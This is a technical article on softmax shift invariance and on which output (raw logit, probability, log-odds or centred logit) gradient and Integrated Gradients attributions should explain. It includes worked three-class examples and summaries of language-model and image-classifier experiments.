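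Kunin and colleagues tested the prediction on VGG-16, which they trained for 100 epochs on Tiny ImageNet (100,000 small photographs in 200 classes). They used a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 256 and four values of weight decay. In their plots, the measured column totals followed the predicted curves almost perfectly, staying flat without weight decay and falling exponentially with it. By the formula above, their runs would have kept about 68% of the initial sum with a decay constant of 0.0001, 14% with 0.0005 and 2% with 0.001. So an ordinary training run can leave a noticeable part of s. With a momentum coefficient of 0.99 and stronger decay, the measured totals overshot zero and oscillated, as the theory predicts. These results are reassuring, but the tests were not very demanding, because the formula follows exactly from the update rule for plain gradient descent.

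Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, prove that a softmax layer with cross-entropy has exactly m independent conserved quantities, its m column totals. This corrects *Neural Mechanics*, which counts 201 translation symmetries for VGG-16, one per class plus one for the bias. By that paper's own argument, there should be one per feature plus one for the bias. That makes 1,025 if the last layer has 1,024 features, which is consistent with the parameter total the paper reports. Marcotte and colleagues also show that with weight decay the conserved quantities vanish at the optimum. Their training experiments track other layers, so they do not retest the column totals.

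*Toward Equation of Motion for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) tracked the sum of weights in such a layer and found a gap between gradient descent and the gradient-flow prediction. A correction for finite step size reduced the gap. This gap should be tiny for the column totals. In the 78,200-step example, the exponential $e^{-\eta\lambda n}$ and the exact power differ by about one part in 10,000.

### Why Adam does not preserve the sum

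Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. The averaged gradients still sum to zero over the classes, but Adam divides each by a different number, so the updates generally don't. Suppose a cat photograph gives a logit of 2 for cat and logits of 1 and 0 for the other two classes. For a feature with value 1, the gradients for the three classes are −0.335, 0.245 and 0.090. On its first step Adam divides each by its own size, which gives −1, 1 and 1. The cat's weight rises by the learning rate η and the other two fall by η, so the sum of all three falls by η. With 1,000 classes, a first step on a single example would raise one weight and lower the other 999.

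Later steps are less extreme because the averages cover many examples, but the denominators still differ. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) reports that in language models they vary strongly with token frequency, and concludes that Adam can make the mean output weights, and with them the mean logit, drift persistently. Larger learning rates can amplify the drift. Marcotte and colleagues found no conserved quantities in two-layer linear networks under a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient, apart from the trivial case with one weight per layer. They did not test the classification layer, but the cat example shows that the column totals change there too.

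Rounding can stop the logit gradients from summing to zero, even without Adam. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) describes how this happens when the correct class's logit is far above the rest. If that class's probability is 0.999999999, it rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so its gradient becomes exactly zero while the other classes keep small positive gradients.

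Developers of large language models have practical reasons to control the drift. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023), the logits of models trained without weight decay diverged to very negative values late in training. (GPT-2's logits are also large negative numbers, though not necessarily for the same reason.) Z-loss, a penalty equal to a small multiple of the squared LogSumExp of the logits, fixed the divergence, and weight decay reduced it in the larger models tested. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), on the open language model OLMo 2, gives the multiple as 10⁻⁴.

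Unlike cross-entropy, z-loss depends on g. Adding a number a to every logit changes the penalty from $10^{-4}\,\mathrm{LSE}^2$ to $10^{-4}(\mathrm{LSE} + a)^2$, so training pushes LogSumExp towards zero. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) observes that monitoring only the cross-entropy would miss such a shift, which changes z-loss directly. If LogSumExp reached zero at every input, each logit would equal its log-probability, but the penalty is too weak and a linear layer too limited to guarantee this.

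Two other remedies act on the last layer's weights. Coupled Adam averages Adam's denominators over the vocabulary, so the updates sum to zero again. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) instead centres the output weights, and argues that z-loss and similar methods treat the symptoms of large logits rather than their cause.

### The same ambiguity in multinomial regression

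Statisticians faced this problem in multinomial logistic regression long before deep learning. The model is a softmax classifier whose logits are weighted sums of the input variables, with one coefficient vector $\beta_i$ per class. Adding the same vector to every $\beta_i$ changes no probability, so data alone cannot determine the coefficients. One solution is to choose a reference class and report only how the other classes' coefficient vectors differ from its own. *A powerful penalized multinomial logistic regression approach* describes both this version and the one with a vector for every class.

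A penalty on the size of the coefficients can also fix the shared part of the logits. *Maximum a posteriori Threshold Genomic Prediction Model for Ordinal Traits* keeps a coefficient vector for every class and uses a ridge penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. Among all coefficients that give the same predictions, this penalty is smallest when each variable's coefficients average zero over the classes, because subtracting the mean from a set of numbers minimizes their sum of squares. Weight decay gradually does the same to the last layer of a network. A lasso penalty, which adds up absolute values, is smallest when the median of each variable's coefficients is zero.

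The three-class example is a model of this kind. Its coefficients for cat, dog and fox are 2, 0 and 0 on x₁, and 0, 1 and 0 on x₂. For the same predictions, these conventions give the cat different coefficients, and therefore different logit gradients:

| Convention | Cat's coefficients on (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|
| Fox as reference class | (2, 0) |
| Dog as reference class | (2, −1) |
| Ridge penalty | (1.33, −0.33) |
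| Lasso penalty | (2, 0) |

A statistician who reports the coefficients with dog as the reference class knows that they compare cats with dogs. Training also sets a convention for a logit map, but the map isn't labeled with it.

### What zero-sum logits imply

The next step is a derivation, not a measurement. Suppose that s has shrunk to zero and that the bias terms also add up to zero, so that the logits sum to zero at every input. Since $f_j = \log p_j + \mathrm{LSE}$ for every class, averaging over the classes gives

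$$\mathrm{LSE}(x) = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_j \log p_j(x), \qquad f_i(x) = \log p_i(x) - \frac{1}{C}\sum_j \log p_j(x)$$

The probabilities now determine every logit and its gradient, so two such networks with the same predictions have the same logit maps. A nonzero sum of the biases would add a constant to the logits without changing their gradients.

At (1, 1) in the three-class example, the log-probabilities are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, with a mean of −1.41. Subtracting the mean gives 1, 0 and −1, the same as centring the original logits of 2, 1 and 0. The log-probability gradients are (0.67, −0.24) for cat, (−1.33, 0.76) for dog and (−1.33, −0.24) for fox, and their mean is (−0.66, 0.09). Subtracting this mean from the cat's gradient gives (1.33, −0.33), the same gradient the ridge penalty gives.

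The implicit density is proportional to the exponential of LogSumExp, which now equals one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities. It is lowest where all classes are equally likely and rises as the classifier gives some of them tiny probabilities. Its unnormalised value is 4.1 at (1, 1) and about 560 at (5, 1), where the cat's probability is 0.9998, although we have assumed nothing about how common either input is. The density can also be high when the classifier doesn't favour a single class. Probabilities of 0.4995, 0.4995 and 0.001 give a value of about 16, so the density at an input that could equally well be a cat or a dog is about four times the density at (1, 1).

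This gives another interpretation of the out-of-distribution detector that used LogSumExp to separate a CIFAR-10 photograph from a house number. If that network's logits summed to zero, the geometric mean of its ten probabilities was about 0.000014 for the photograph and 0.0008 for the house number. The detector would then be using how small the probabilities of the other classes were, which the highest probability barely reflects once it is close to one. Its score would contain no information about the inputs beyond the full list of probabilities.

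This also changes the interpretation of the comparison between robust CIFAR-10 classifiers and a diffusion model, which used the sum of the ten logit gradients. That sum is zero everywhere if s is zero, but even a small remainder of the initial s would give a clear picture once the map was rescaled. If those classifiers were trained without Adam, the picture would show a random weighting of the learned features. Its resemblance to the diffusion model's gradient would then come from the features, because the loss did not train that weighting to represent a density.

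### Where the argument fails

The derivation assumes a linear last layer whose weights are used only to compute logits. Many language models also use these weights to represent input tokens, and the gradients from that use need not add up to zero. Gemma 2 squeezes each logit into a fixed range, with a default bound of 30, so adding the same number to every logit before this step changes the probabilities. Extra loss terms on the raw logits, such as score matching or z-loss, also affect s.

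Even when all the conditions hold, zero-sum logits are only a convention that results from weight decay. Anyone with access to the weights can change it by adding a vector u to every row of W, which adds u · h(x) to every logit. This leaves the architecture and every prediction unchanged. An auditor could detect the change by checking whether the rows sum to zero, and undo it by subtracting the average row from each. That check would miss the VGG19 edit, because Lerma and Lucas added a number to the logits without changing W.

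## Which output should an attribution explain?

An attribution method explains a single number, and a softmax classifier has at least six candidates for each class: the raw logit, the probability, the log-probability, the log-odds, the centred logit, and the difference between the logit and a rival's. Adding the same function g to every logit changes the raw logit but none of the others. The other five compare the class with its rivals, and their attribution maps can disagree because not all of them give the rivals the same weights. The probability, log-probability and log-odds use the same weights at any one input, so their gradients there differ only in scale.

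### The case for the raw logit

Simonyan and colleagues synthesised images that maximise a class's logit. They chose the logit over the probability because a class's probability can rise merely when the other classes' scores fall, and they wanted the optimisation to concentrate on one class. They also tried maximising the probability, but reported that the results were not visually prominent.

The fox in the three-class example illustrates their worry. Its logit is 0 at every input, so no feature raises or lowers it. But the gradient of its log-probability at (1, 1) is (−1.33, −0.24), because lowering x₁ and x₂ reduces the logits of cat and dog. An image optimised for the fox's probability would therefore look as little as possible like a cat or a dog.

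Whether the fox's score rises or its rivals' scores fall depends on g, the function added to every logit. In the altered classifier, which adds 5x₂ − 2x₁ to every logit, the fox's logit gradient is (−2, 5), but all the probabilities are the same as before. Evidence for the fox can be separated from evidence against its rivals only if the overall level of the logits is meaningful, as it is in a network whose implicit density has been trained. In such a network, the raw logit is the right output to explain when asking what would make an image more typical of foxes.

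Saturation is a more practical reason to prefer logits. The gradient of a probability nearly vanishes when the model is confident, while the logit gradient can stay large, as it does at (5, 1) in the three-class example. Grad-CAM avoids this problem because it is defined using the logit's gradient. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, but they accept that Grad-CAM and similar methods may work better with logits because of saturation.

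A related problem affects methods that use finite differences instead of gradients. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, which presents the full version of DeepLIFT, consider a sigmoid output whose logit is x₁ + x₂. The reference input is (0, 0), which gives an output of 0.5. If x₁ = 50 and x₂ = 0, the output is almost exactly 1, and DeepLIFT credits the rise of 0.5 to x₁. If both inputs are 100, the output is still almost 1, but each input gets 0.25. The contribution of x₁ to the logit has doubled, but its score has halved. Shrikumar et al. therefore recommend attributing the logit when the output is a sigmoid or a softmax. The logit of a sigmoid is the log-odds, so their example supports attributing the log-odds at least as well as the raw logit of a softmax. For softmax, they also add a correction that removes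 the part shared by all classes.

Logits are still a common target in work on language models. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) look for the input words and internal components that contribute to a model's next token. Their method propagates the chosen token's row of last-layer weights backwards through the network in one pass, with the activations frozen.

One argument for stopping at the logit is that the derivatives of softmax vanish when the model assigns nearly all the probability to one next token. Another is that any approximation error at the softmax would spread through the whole network, because no linear connection bypasses that step.

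They acknowledge that a logit target misses components that work by suppressing rival tokens. In one of their tests, a model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. When they restored the model's components in order of importance, the probability of the correct name rose to more than 1.4 times its original value, then fell as components that oppose the answer were restored. They attribute this partly to the choice of logits, which leaves out the gain from suppressing competing tokens. Their method still ranked input words better than every alternative they tried on three text datasets, as measured by changes in the probability of the correct token. These tests compare whole methods, so they don't isolate the effect of choosing logits.

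Neither reason counts against explaining a difference between two logits. With the activations frozen, the backward pass is linear in the last-layer row it starts from, so it could start from the chosen token's row minus another token's row, or minus the average row, with the same amount of computation. Either subtraction would remove any function that the last layer adds to every logit. This matters for language models because Adam lets the component shared by all the rows of that layer drift.

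### The case for probabilities

A classifier reports probabilities, and its loss depends on them. Lerma and Lucas describe two views of a classifier. Either the logits are its real output and softmax is a convenient way to display them, or the probabilities are its real output and the logits are an intermediate step. They point out that the first view would require a loss with target values for the logits, and standard training has no such targets.

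Their main argument is that a logit map can give a score of any size to a feature that raises every logit equally, even though such a feature has no effect on any probability.

Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *ECSEL*, state the general rule for a classifier whose logits are sums of power-law terms. A feature raises a class's probability only if its effect on that class's logit exceeds the probability-weighted average of its effects on all the logits. This is why x₂ lowers the cat's probability in the three-class example without affecting the cat's logit.

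Lerma and Lucas also relate the probability to the loss. For an example of class c, the loss is −log p_c, so

$$p_c = \exp(-\ell_c), \qquad \nabla p_c = -p_c\,\nabla \ell_c$$

Their printed formula has a sign error, which sets the gradient of p_c equal to the gradient of −exp(ℓ_c). The result has the right direction but is too large by a factor of 1/p_c², which is about 2.3 for the cat at (1, 1). The error does not affect their conclusion that the probability of the correct class captures a feature's whole effect on the loss, whereas a single logit does not. However, the log-probability and the log-odds also capture it, since each is a function of p_c alone. The argument therefore rules out the raw logit but does not favour the probability over the other two.

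The choice also matters for methods that don't use gradients. *Score-CAM* (2019) weights each feature map of an image network by a class score from a separate forward pass. It uses probabilities as the scores, arguing that the size of a logit varies unpredictably from pass to pass. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, the map for "cat" covered both animals when the weights were logits, while using probabilities separated them. This is only one picture, but the reasoning is sound because each logit includes the value of g for its pass.

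### Why three targets give the same map

The log-odds of a class compare its probability with the total probability of all its rivals. The denominators of softmax cancel in this ratio, which leaves

$$\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} = f_c - \log\sum_{j\neq c}\exp f_j$$

The chain rule expresses the gradients of the probability and the log-odds as multiples of the log-probability gradient:

$$\nabla p_c = p_c\,\nabla\log p_c, \qquad \nabla\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} = \frac{1}{1-p_c}\,\nabla\log p_c$$

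The factors for the probability, the log-probability and the log-odds are therefore p_c, 1 and 1/(1 − p_c). They are positive and the same for every input coordinate, so the three gradients point in the same direction. Dividing each map by its largest absolute value makes the three maps identical. The same is true of Grad-CAM, because each factor multiplies every gradient at the internal layer equally.

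| Target for the cat | Gradient at (1, 1) | Gradient at (5, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logit | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Probability | (0.45, −0.16) | (0.0003, −0.0001) |
| Log-probability | (0.67, −0.24) | (0.0003, −0.0001) |
| Log-odds | (2, −0.73) | (2, −0.73) |

The log-odds gradient stays the same size when the model becomes confident, so saturation is not a reason to accept the raw logit and its dependence on g. The probability gradient also vanishes when the probability is close to zero, but the log-probability gradient does not. For example, the fox has a probability of about 0.00005 at (5, 1). The gradient of its probability is about (−0.0001, 0), while the gradients of its log-probability and log-odds are both about (−2, 0).

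If a probability rounds to exactly 1, the log-odds computed from it are infinite. Calculating them from the logits with the formula above avoids this.

Other functions of the logit don't have this property. According to Lerma and Lucas, the implementation of Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, applies an exponential to the logit. This makes the score positive, like a probability, but the gradient of exp(f_c) is a multiple of the logit gradient, so it still contains ∇g.

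The log-odds can also give a change near certainty as much weight as a change people would care about more. A rise in probability from 0.9999 to 0.999999 adds about 4.6 to the log-odds, as does a rise from 0.5 to 0.99. Someone who only wants to know why a model became fairly sure of its answer may find the probability more useful.

### Adding gradients over tokens or along a path

The gradients of the three targets are parallel at any single input, but their relative lengths depend on p_c. Because p_c varies between inputs, gradients summed over several inputs can point in different directions for different targets.

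*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) describes the same problem in searching for the training documents that taught a language model a fact. The gradients are taken with respect to the model's weights instead of its input, but cross-entropy still multiplies each token's log-odds gradient by 1 − p. A document's gradient is a sum over its tokens, so a token that the model predicts confidently contributes almost nothing, even if it states the fact in question. In one test with invented facts, a simple gradient comparison recovered 1% of the supporting documents with cross-entropy and 35% with log-odds. Using log-odds and keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens of each document raised this to 100%.

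Log-probabilities have a different advantage when the output is a long text. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of theirs. The log-odds of a response are not the sum of the log-odds of its tokens.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to explain full responses, including the model's reasoning. It replaces the prompt tokens of interest with an end-of-sequence token, keeps the response fixed, and measures how much the response's log-probability changes. It then divides this change among the replaced tokens. The scores are positive for tokens that support the response, negative for tokens that oppose it, and sum to the measured change.

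To divide the change, the method compares the two runs at each operation, including the final softmax, and uses the ratio of output change to input change instead of a derivative. This avoids the vanishing derivatives that led Jantsch and colleagues to stop at the logit. If the context raises a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.9999, its log-probability rises by 4.6. The method distributes all of that increase, although the derivative at the original input contains the factor 1 − p = 0.0001.

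Integrated Gradients also adds gradients from many places, in this case points on the path from the baseline to the input. Suppose that a cat's log-odds rise from −9 at a black image to 9 at the photograph. All the pixels brighten together along the path, but the network may respond to different parts of the picture at different stages. Let the tail raise the log-odds from −9 to −3, then the whiskers from −3 to 2, and finally the ears from 2 to 9. Integrated Gradients gives these attributions:

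| Part of the picture | Log-odds | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail | 6 | 5.95 | 0.05 |
| Whiskers | 5 | 2.92 | 0.83 |
| Ears | 7 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

Each target ranks a different part first. The log-odds count every stage equally, so the ears come first because they produced the largest rise. The log-probability gives most of the credit to the tail, which made the cat much less improbable, and almost none to the ears, which acted when the probability was already high. The probability gives most of the credit to the whiskers, which raised it from 0.05 to 0.88. All three columns are correct attributions of the chosen output, and none depends on g. The example is artificial, but Lerma and Lucas similarly remark that probabilities and log-probabilities gave nearly the same pictures with Grad-CAM and visibly different ones with a path-based version of it.

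### Integrated Gradients of a shifted logit

Integration and differentiation are both linear, so the attributions for a shifted logit are the sum of two sets of attributions:

$$\mathrm{IG}_d(f_c + g) = \mathrm{IG}_d(f_c) + \mathrm{IG}_d(g)$$

In the three-class example, with a baseline of (0, 0), adding g = 5x₂ − 2x₁ changes the cat's attributions from (2, 0) to (0, 5) because the attributions for g are (−2, 5). A longer path or a finer approximation of the integral wouldn't prevent this change, because the method computes the attributions for f_c + g correctly.

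Completeness does not remove this arbitrariness either. The shift g = 5x₂ − 5x₁ is zero at both the baseline and the input, so the cat's logit still rises from 0 to 2. The attributions for g are (−5, 5), and adding them changes the logit's attributions from (2, 0) to (−3, 5). The total is still 2, but x₁ now has a negative score instead of all the credit.

Lerma and Lucas insist on probabilities for Integrated Gradients so that the method stays model-agnostic, meaning that networks with the same predictions get the same attributions. This is a good reason to reject raw logits, but the log-probability, the log-odds, the centred logit and the logit difference also meet the requirement, because they are all functions of the probabilities.

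### Comparing a class with its rivals

For each target that does not depend on g, the gradient is a weighted sum of the logit gradients. The weights add up to zero, so ∇g cancels.

Because softmax is shift invariant, Shrikumar and colleagues correct DeepLIFT's scores by taking a feature's contribution to the chosen logit and subtracting the mean of its contributions to all the logits. Their 2016 paper subtracted averages from the last layer's weights, whereas this version adjusts the finished scores and works for any feature. For a method that is linear in its target, such as the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients, the same subtraction gives the attribution of the centred logit.

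Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), propose a different comparison. They argue that an explanation of a single class misses what separates it from the others, since a feature that is important for one class may be just as important for another. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, set out the method. From the explanation φ of the target class t, it subtracts a weighted average of the other classes' explanations:

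$$\phi^t_{\text{weighted}} = \phi^t - \sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s\,\phi^s, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{\exp f_s}{\sum_{k\neq t}\exp f_k}$$

The weights are a softmax over the rivals alone, so α_s = p_s/(1 − p_t). When the explanation is the gradient, the weighted map equals the gradient of the log-odds. It is also parallel to the gradient of the probability, and Eriksson and colleagues compute it by starting from the probability.

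The review compares this weighted contrast with a max contrast, which subtracts only the strongest rival, and a mean contrast, which is meant to subtract the average of the others. Eriksson and colleagues' printed formula for the mean contrast subtracts the sum of the other gradients without dividing by their number, so its weights add up to 2 − C instead of zero. For the cat at (1, 1), it gives (2, −1) in the original classifier and (4, −6) in the altered one, so it depends on g. Eriksson and colleagues mention a tiny scaling factor elsewhere, so their experiments probably used the average. With the division by C − 1, the mean contrast is C/(C − 1) times the gradient of the centred logit.

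The following table shows the weights of the dog and fox logits in each target, scaled so that the cat logit has weight 1.

| Target for the cat at (1, 1) | Weight on dog | Weight on fox | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, log-probability or probability | 0.73 | 0.27 | (2, −0.73) |
| Centred logit | 0.5 | 0.5 | (2, −0.5) |
| Cat minus dog | 1 | 0 | (2, −1) |
| Cat minus fox | 0 | 1 | (2, 0) |

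With only two classes, the single rival always gets the full weight, so the targets' gradients differ only in scale. With three or more classes, each target measures something different.

**The logit difference** is the output to explain when the user wants to know why the model favours one class over a chosen rival, such as a cat over a dog. It equals the log of the ratio of their probabilities, and Lumadjeng and colleagues use its derivative to measure how a feature affects the decision boundary between the two classes. It doesn't saturate, and it leaves out every other class.

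A digit experiment with DeepLIFT is a good use of the difference between two class scores. Shrikumar and colleagues wanted to erase pixels from an image of an 8 so that it would look more like a 3 or a 6. They ranked the pixels by their score for 8 minus their score for the other digit and erased up to 157 of the 784. Then they measured the change in the log of the ratio between the two digits' probabilities. Subtracting each pixel's mean contribution over the classes does not change this ranking, because the mean cancels in the difference.

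The drawback is that someone has to choose the rival. The max contrast makes this choice automatic, but the maps of the two most probable classes are exact negatives of each other, as Eriksson and colleagues also observed. In the example they are (2, −1) for cat and (−2, 1) for dog. If two rivals are almost equally likely, a tiny change in the image can also switch which one is stronger and abruptly change the map.

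Attributing **the log-odds** explains why the model favours "cat" over all the alternatives, each weighted by how plausible the model finds it for this input. An unlikely class hardly affects the map, and the weights change with the probabilities.

An attribution of the **centred logit** explains why "cat" scores higher than the average class. It doesn't require choosing a rival class, and the centred logit doesn't saturate. But the average weights all classes equally, even improbable ones, so the attribution depends on which classes the designer included.

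The difference between these questions grows with the number of classes. Suppose a network with 1,000 classes gives a photograph a probability of 0.6 for cat, 0.39 for dog, and 0.01 in total for the other 998 classes. Raising a fur feature by one unit adds 3 to the cat and dog logits and nothing to the rest. Raising a pointed-ears feature by one unit adds 1 to the cat logit and subtracts 1 from the dog logit.

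| Target | Effect of fur | Effect of pointed ears |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logit of cat | 3 | 1 |
| Centred logit of cat | 2.99 | 1 |
| Log-odds of cat | 0.08 | 1.98 |
| Cat minus dog | 0 | 2 |
| Cat minus truck | 3 | 1 |

Fur matters most when "cat" is compared with the average class or a truck, because trucks and most of the 1,000 classes have no fur. It barely matters for the log-odds, because the only other likely class, "dog", also has fur. A user asking why the network chose "cat" for this photograph probably wants the log-odds or the difference from "dog". The centred logit would suit someone asking what the network associates with cats in general. The raw logit agrees with the centred logit here only because the example has no large shared part.

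### Subtract before taking absolute values

A contrast removes g only if the subtraction comes before any nonlinear step, such as taking the absolute values that saliency maps often show. In the altered classifier, the absolute logit gradients are (0, 5) for cat and (2, 6) for dog, and subtracting the dog map from the cat map gives (−2, −1). In the original classifier, the same procedure gives (2, −1). Subtracting the signed gradients first and then taking absolute values gives (2, 1) in both classifiers.

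Grad-CAM similarly keeps only the positive part of the map. Eriksson and colleagues follow Wang and Wang in leaving this step out so that they can combine the maps of different classes linearly. They also tried FullGrad, which takes absolute values in its calculation. Removing the absolute values made the method linear, but every value in the resulting maps was negative, and they had to normalise the maps to see any contrast between classes.

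Integrated Gradients also needs care with the log-odds. It is linear in its target, but the weights α_s change along the path. In the three-class example, the attributions for the three logits are (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Combining them with the weights at (1, 1) gives (2, −0.73), which adds up to 1.27. Applying Integrated Gradients directly to the log-odds gives (2, −0.62), which adds up to 1.38, the actual change in the log-odds between the baseline and the input. The centred logit and the difference between two chosen logits have constant weights, so subtracting the logits first gives the same result as subtracting the finished attributions.

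## How much does the choice of output change attributions in practice?

Experiments from 2026 show that the choice of output can change an attribution a great deal. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, one method's rankings of the input words passed a test on 6% of examples when the method explained the raw logit and on 99% when it explained the centred logit. Centring removes only the shared function g, so g accounts for this difference. Two experiments with Integrated Gradients, one on a language model and one on image classifiers, also found large differences between attributions for logits and attributions for probabilities. But g cannot explain the largest disagreement in the language model experiment, and it may have little to do with the image classifier result.

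### Scoring a perturbation test

In the pixel-perturbation test, researchers delete input features in order of their attribution scores and record how the output changes. Language-model researchers use the same test on text, where they can delete a token by setting its embedding to zero.

The researcher has to choose an output twice, once for the attribution and once for the test. Srinivas and Fleuret showed that a test on a logit measures a ratio of implicit densities, so g affects it. If x′ is the damaged input, then

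$$\tilde f_i(x') - \tilde f_i(x) = f_i(x') - f_i(x) + g(x') - g(x)$$

The three-class example shows what can go wrong. The original classifier has the logits 2x₁, x₂ and 0, and the altered one adds 5x₂ − 2x₁ to each. Deleting a feature at (1, 1) means setting it to 0, which has these effects on the cat's outputs:

| Deleted feature | Change in logit, original | Change in logit, altered | Change in probability, both |
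|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | −2 | 0 | −0.45 |
| x₂ | 0 | −5 | +0.12 |

The logit gradient is (2, 0) in the original classifier and (0, 5) in the altered one. If the test uses logits, both maps pass perfectly, because in each classifier only the highlighted feature affects the logit. The test cannot detect g's distortion of a map, because g distorts the test in the same way. If the test uses probabilities, the altered map fails, because deleting x₂ makes the cat more likely.

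Srinivas and Fleuret's advice to measure probability or accuracy avoids this problem. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) followed the same reasoning in *Every Component Is a Lookup*. The published test they adapted for language models recorded the target token's logit after each deletion. They recorded its probability instead, noting that a logit can even move in the opposite direction to the probability.

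*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) proposes instead that the test should measure the same score that the method attributed. Otherwise, a researcher might reject a correct attribution of one score because it does poorly on a test of another. This rule works well for the probability, the log-odds or any other output that does not depend on g, but for the raw logit it leads to the circular test in the table above.

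### Raw and centred logits in GPT-2

Chen and colleagues made the clearest measurement of the shared part's effect. They used GPT-2 small and 300 sentences of 8 to 45 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text. They took the model's most likely next token as the target and kept a sentence only if this token was a word with a probability of at least 0.1. Without this filter, two thirds of the targets would have been line breaks and punctuation, which become more likely as the test destroys the context.

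The test deletes each sentence's tokens one at a time, first from most to least relevant and then from least to most relevant. A good ranking makes the target's probability fall quickly in the first run and slowly in the second. A sentence passes if the area between the two probability curves is positive. Random rankings passed on 49% of sentences.

One of the methods Chen and colleagues tested was AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for transformers such as GPT-2. LRP distributes the value of the chosen output among the input tokens, and GPT-2's raw logit for the target token is around −100. When they started from this logit, the relevances had a negative sum on 99.5% of examples, and AttnLRP passed on only 6%. When they started from the centred logit, it passed on 99%, with an average area of 0.066 between the curves.

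A pass rate of 6% is much worse than guessing, so the rankings from the raw logit must have been nearly reversed. To see how this can happen, suppose the target's centred logit is 8 and the mean logit is −108, which makes the raw logit −100. If the first of two tokens accounts for three quarters of both numbers, it receives 6 from the centred logit and −81 from the mean logit, for a total of −75. The second token receives 2 − 27 = −25. The centred logit therefore ranks the first token higher, but the raw logit ranks it lower. Real texts will not split the two parts in exactly the same proportions, but the near-complete reversal suggests that the tokens with the most influence on the centred logit also tend to receive most of the negative mean logit.

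The two runs may not have used the same examples, since no whole number of sentences out of 300 gives 99.5%, but a different sample is very unlikely to explain a change from 6% to 99%. Chen and colleagues don't report the area for the raw logit.

This result is stronger evidence about LRP than about gradients. A large offset can dominate LRP scores even if it is nearly the same for every text. Gradients and Integrated Gradients measure changes in the output, so a constant offset does not affect them. If GPT-2's mean logit were close to −108 for all texts, its input gradient could be close to zero while AttnLRP still distributed the whole −108. The experiment shows that the shared part can ruin an LRP map, but it does not measure the size of ∇g in GPT-2.

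The test is also fairly easy to pass. Information Flow Routes, a method whose scores do not depend on the target token, passed on 99% of the sentences, and its area of 0.084 was larger than AttnLRP's. So a method can do well by finding the words that matter for whatever the model predicts next. The 99% for the centred logit is good evidence that centring repaired the ranking, but weaker evidence that the map explains why the model chose this particular token.

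### Three outputs of one language model

Nguyen had OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model, answer 120 questions from Natural Questions Open, a public question-answering dataset, in at most 16 tokens each. Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients, with an all-zero embedding as the baseline, to the logit, the log-probability and the probability of the same token, and compared the three resulting rankings of the prompt tokens.

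A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The top-five overlap is the average fraction of the five highest-ranked tokens that two rankings share.

| Outputs | Rank correlation | Top-five overlap | Can g contribute to the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 | No |

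For comparison, Nguyen also changed which tokens could receive attribution. When the model's own earlier words were excluded, the new ranking of the prompt tokens had a correlation of 0.63 and an overlap of 0.56 with the old one. Choosing a different output therefore reordered the prompt tokens about as much as excluding those words did.

The probability and the log-probability, the two outputs that don't depend on g, disagree the most. Their gradients are parallel at any single input, so apart from numerical error the disagreement must come from the path, as it did for the tail, whiskers and ears of the cat. The answer token is probably very unlikely near the all-zero baseline, so the early part of the path contributes almost nothing to the probability's attributions but a lot to the log-probability's.

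The differences between the logit and the other two outputs are harder to interpret. Switching from the logit to the log-probability removes ∇g, but it also takes rival tokens into account and shrinks the gradient wherever the model is confident. The correlation of 0.57 reflects all three effects. The logit's ranking is closer to each of the other two than they are to each other. If a large shared part had dominated the logit's attributions, we would expect its ranking to differ most from the others, so this result suggests that g was not the main source of disagreement in this experiment.

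Numerical error probably accounts for some of the disagreement. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. As Integrated Gradients moves along the path, the router's choices change and the output jumps, but the gradient does not capture the jumps. The attributions should add up to the change in the output, but on 60 of the questions Nguyen found a median error of 56% of that change with 20 steps along the path, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When Nguyen fixed the router's choices to those for the real prompt, the error at 200 steps fell to 17%.

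Errors of this size could make two rankings differ even if they explained the same output. Nguyen does not compare rankings for the same output computed with different numbers of steps, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 0.47 and 1 is noise. But the rankings are not all noise, since the logit's attributions beat random orderings on 91% of the generated tokens when Nguyen deleted the top-ranked tokens, and on 78% when Nguyen started without them and put them back.

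### Logits and probabilities in image classifiers

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of Integrated Gradients whose path starts from a black image and adds the broad structure of the photograph before the fine detail. They normally explain the probability, but they also tried the logit, with three classifiers (ResNet18, VGG16 and InceptionV3) on three datasets (ImageNet, pet breeds and flowers).

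The main measure, DiffID, is the score on an insertion test minus the score on a deletion test. The insertion test adds pixels in order of importance and averages the model's confidence in the class along the way, so a higher score is better. The deletion test removes pixels in the same order, so a lower score is better. For ResNet18 on ImageNet, the insertion score was 0.380 and the deletion score 0.038, for a DiffID of 0.342.

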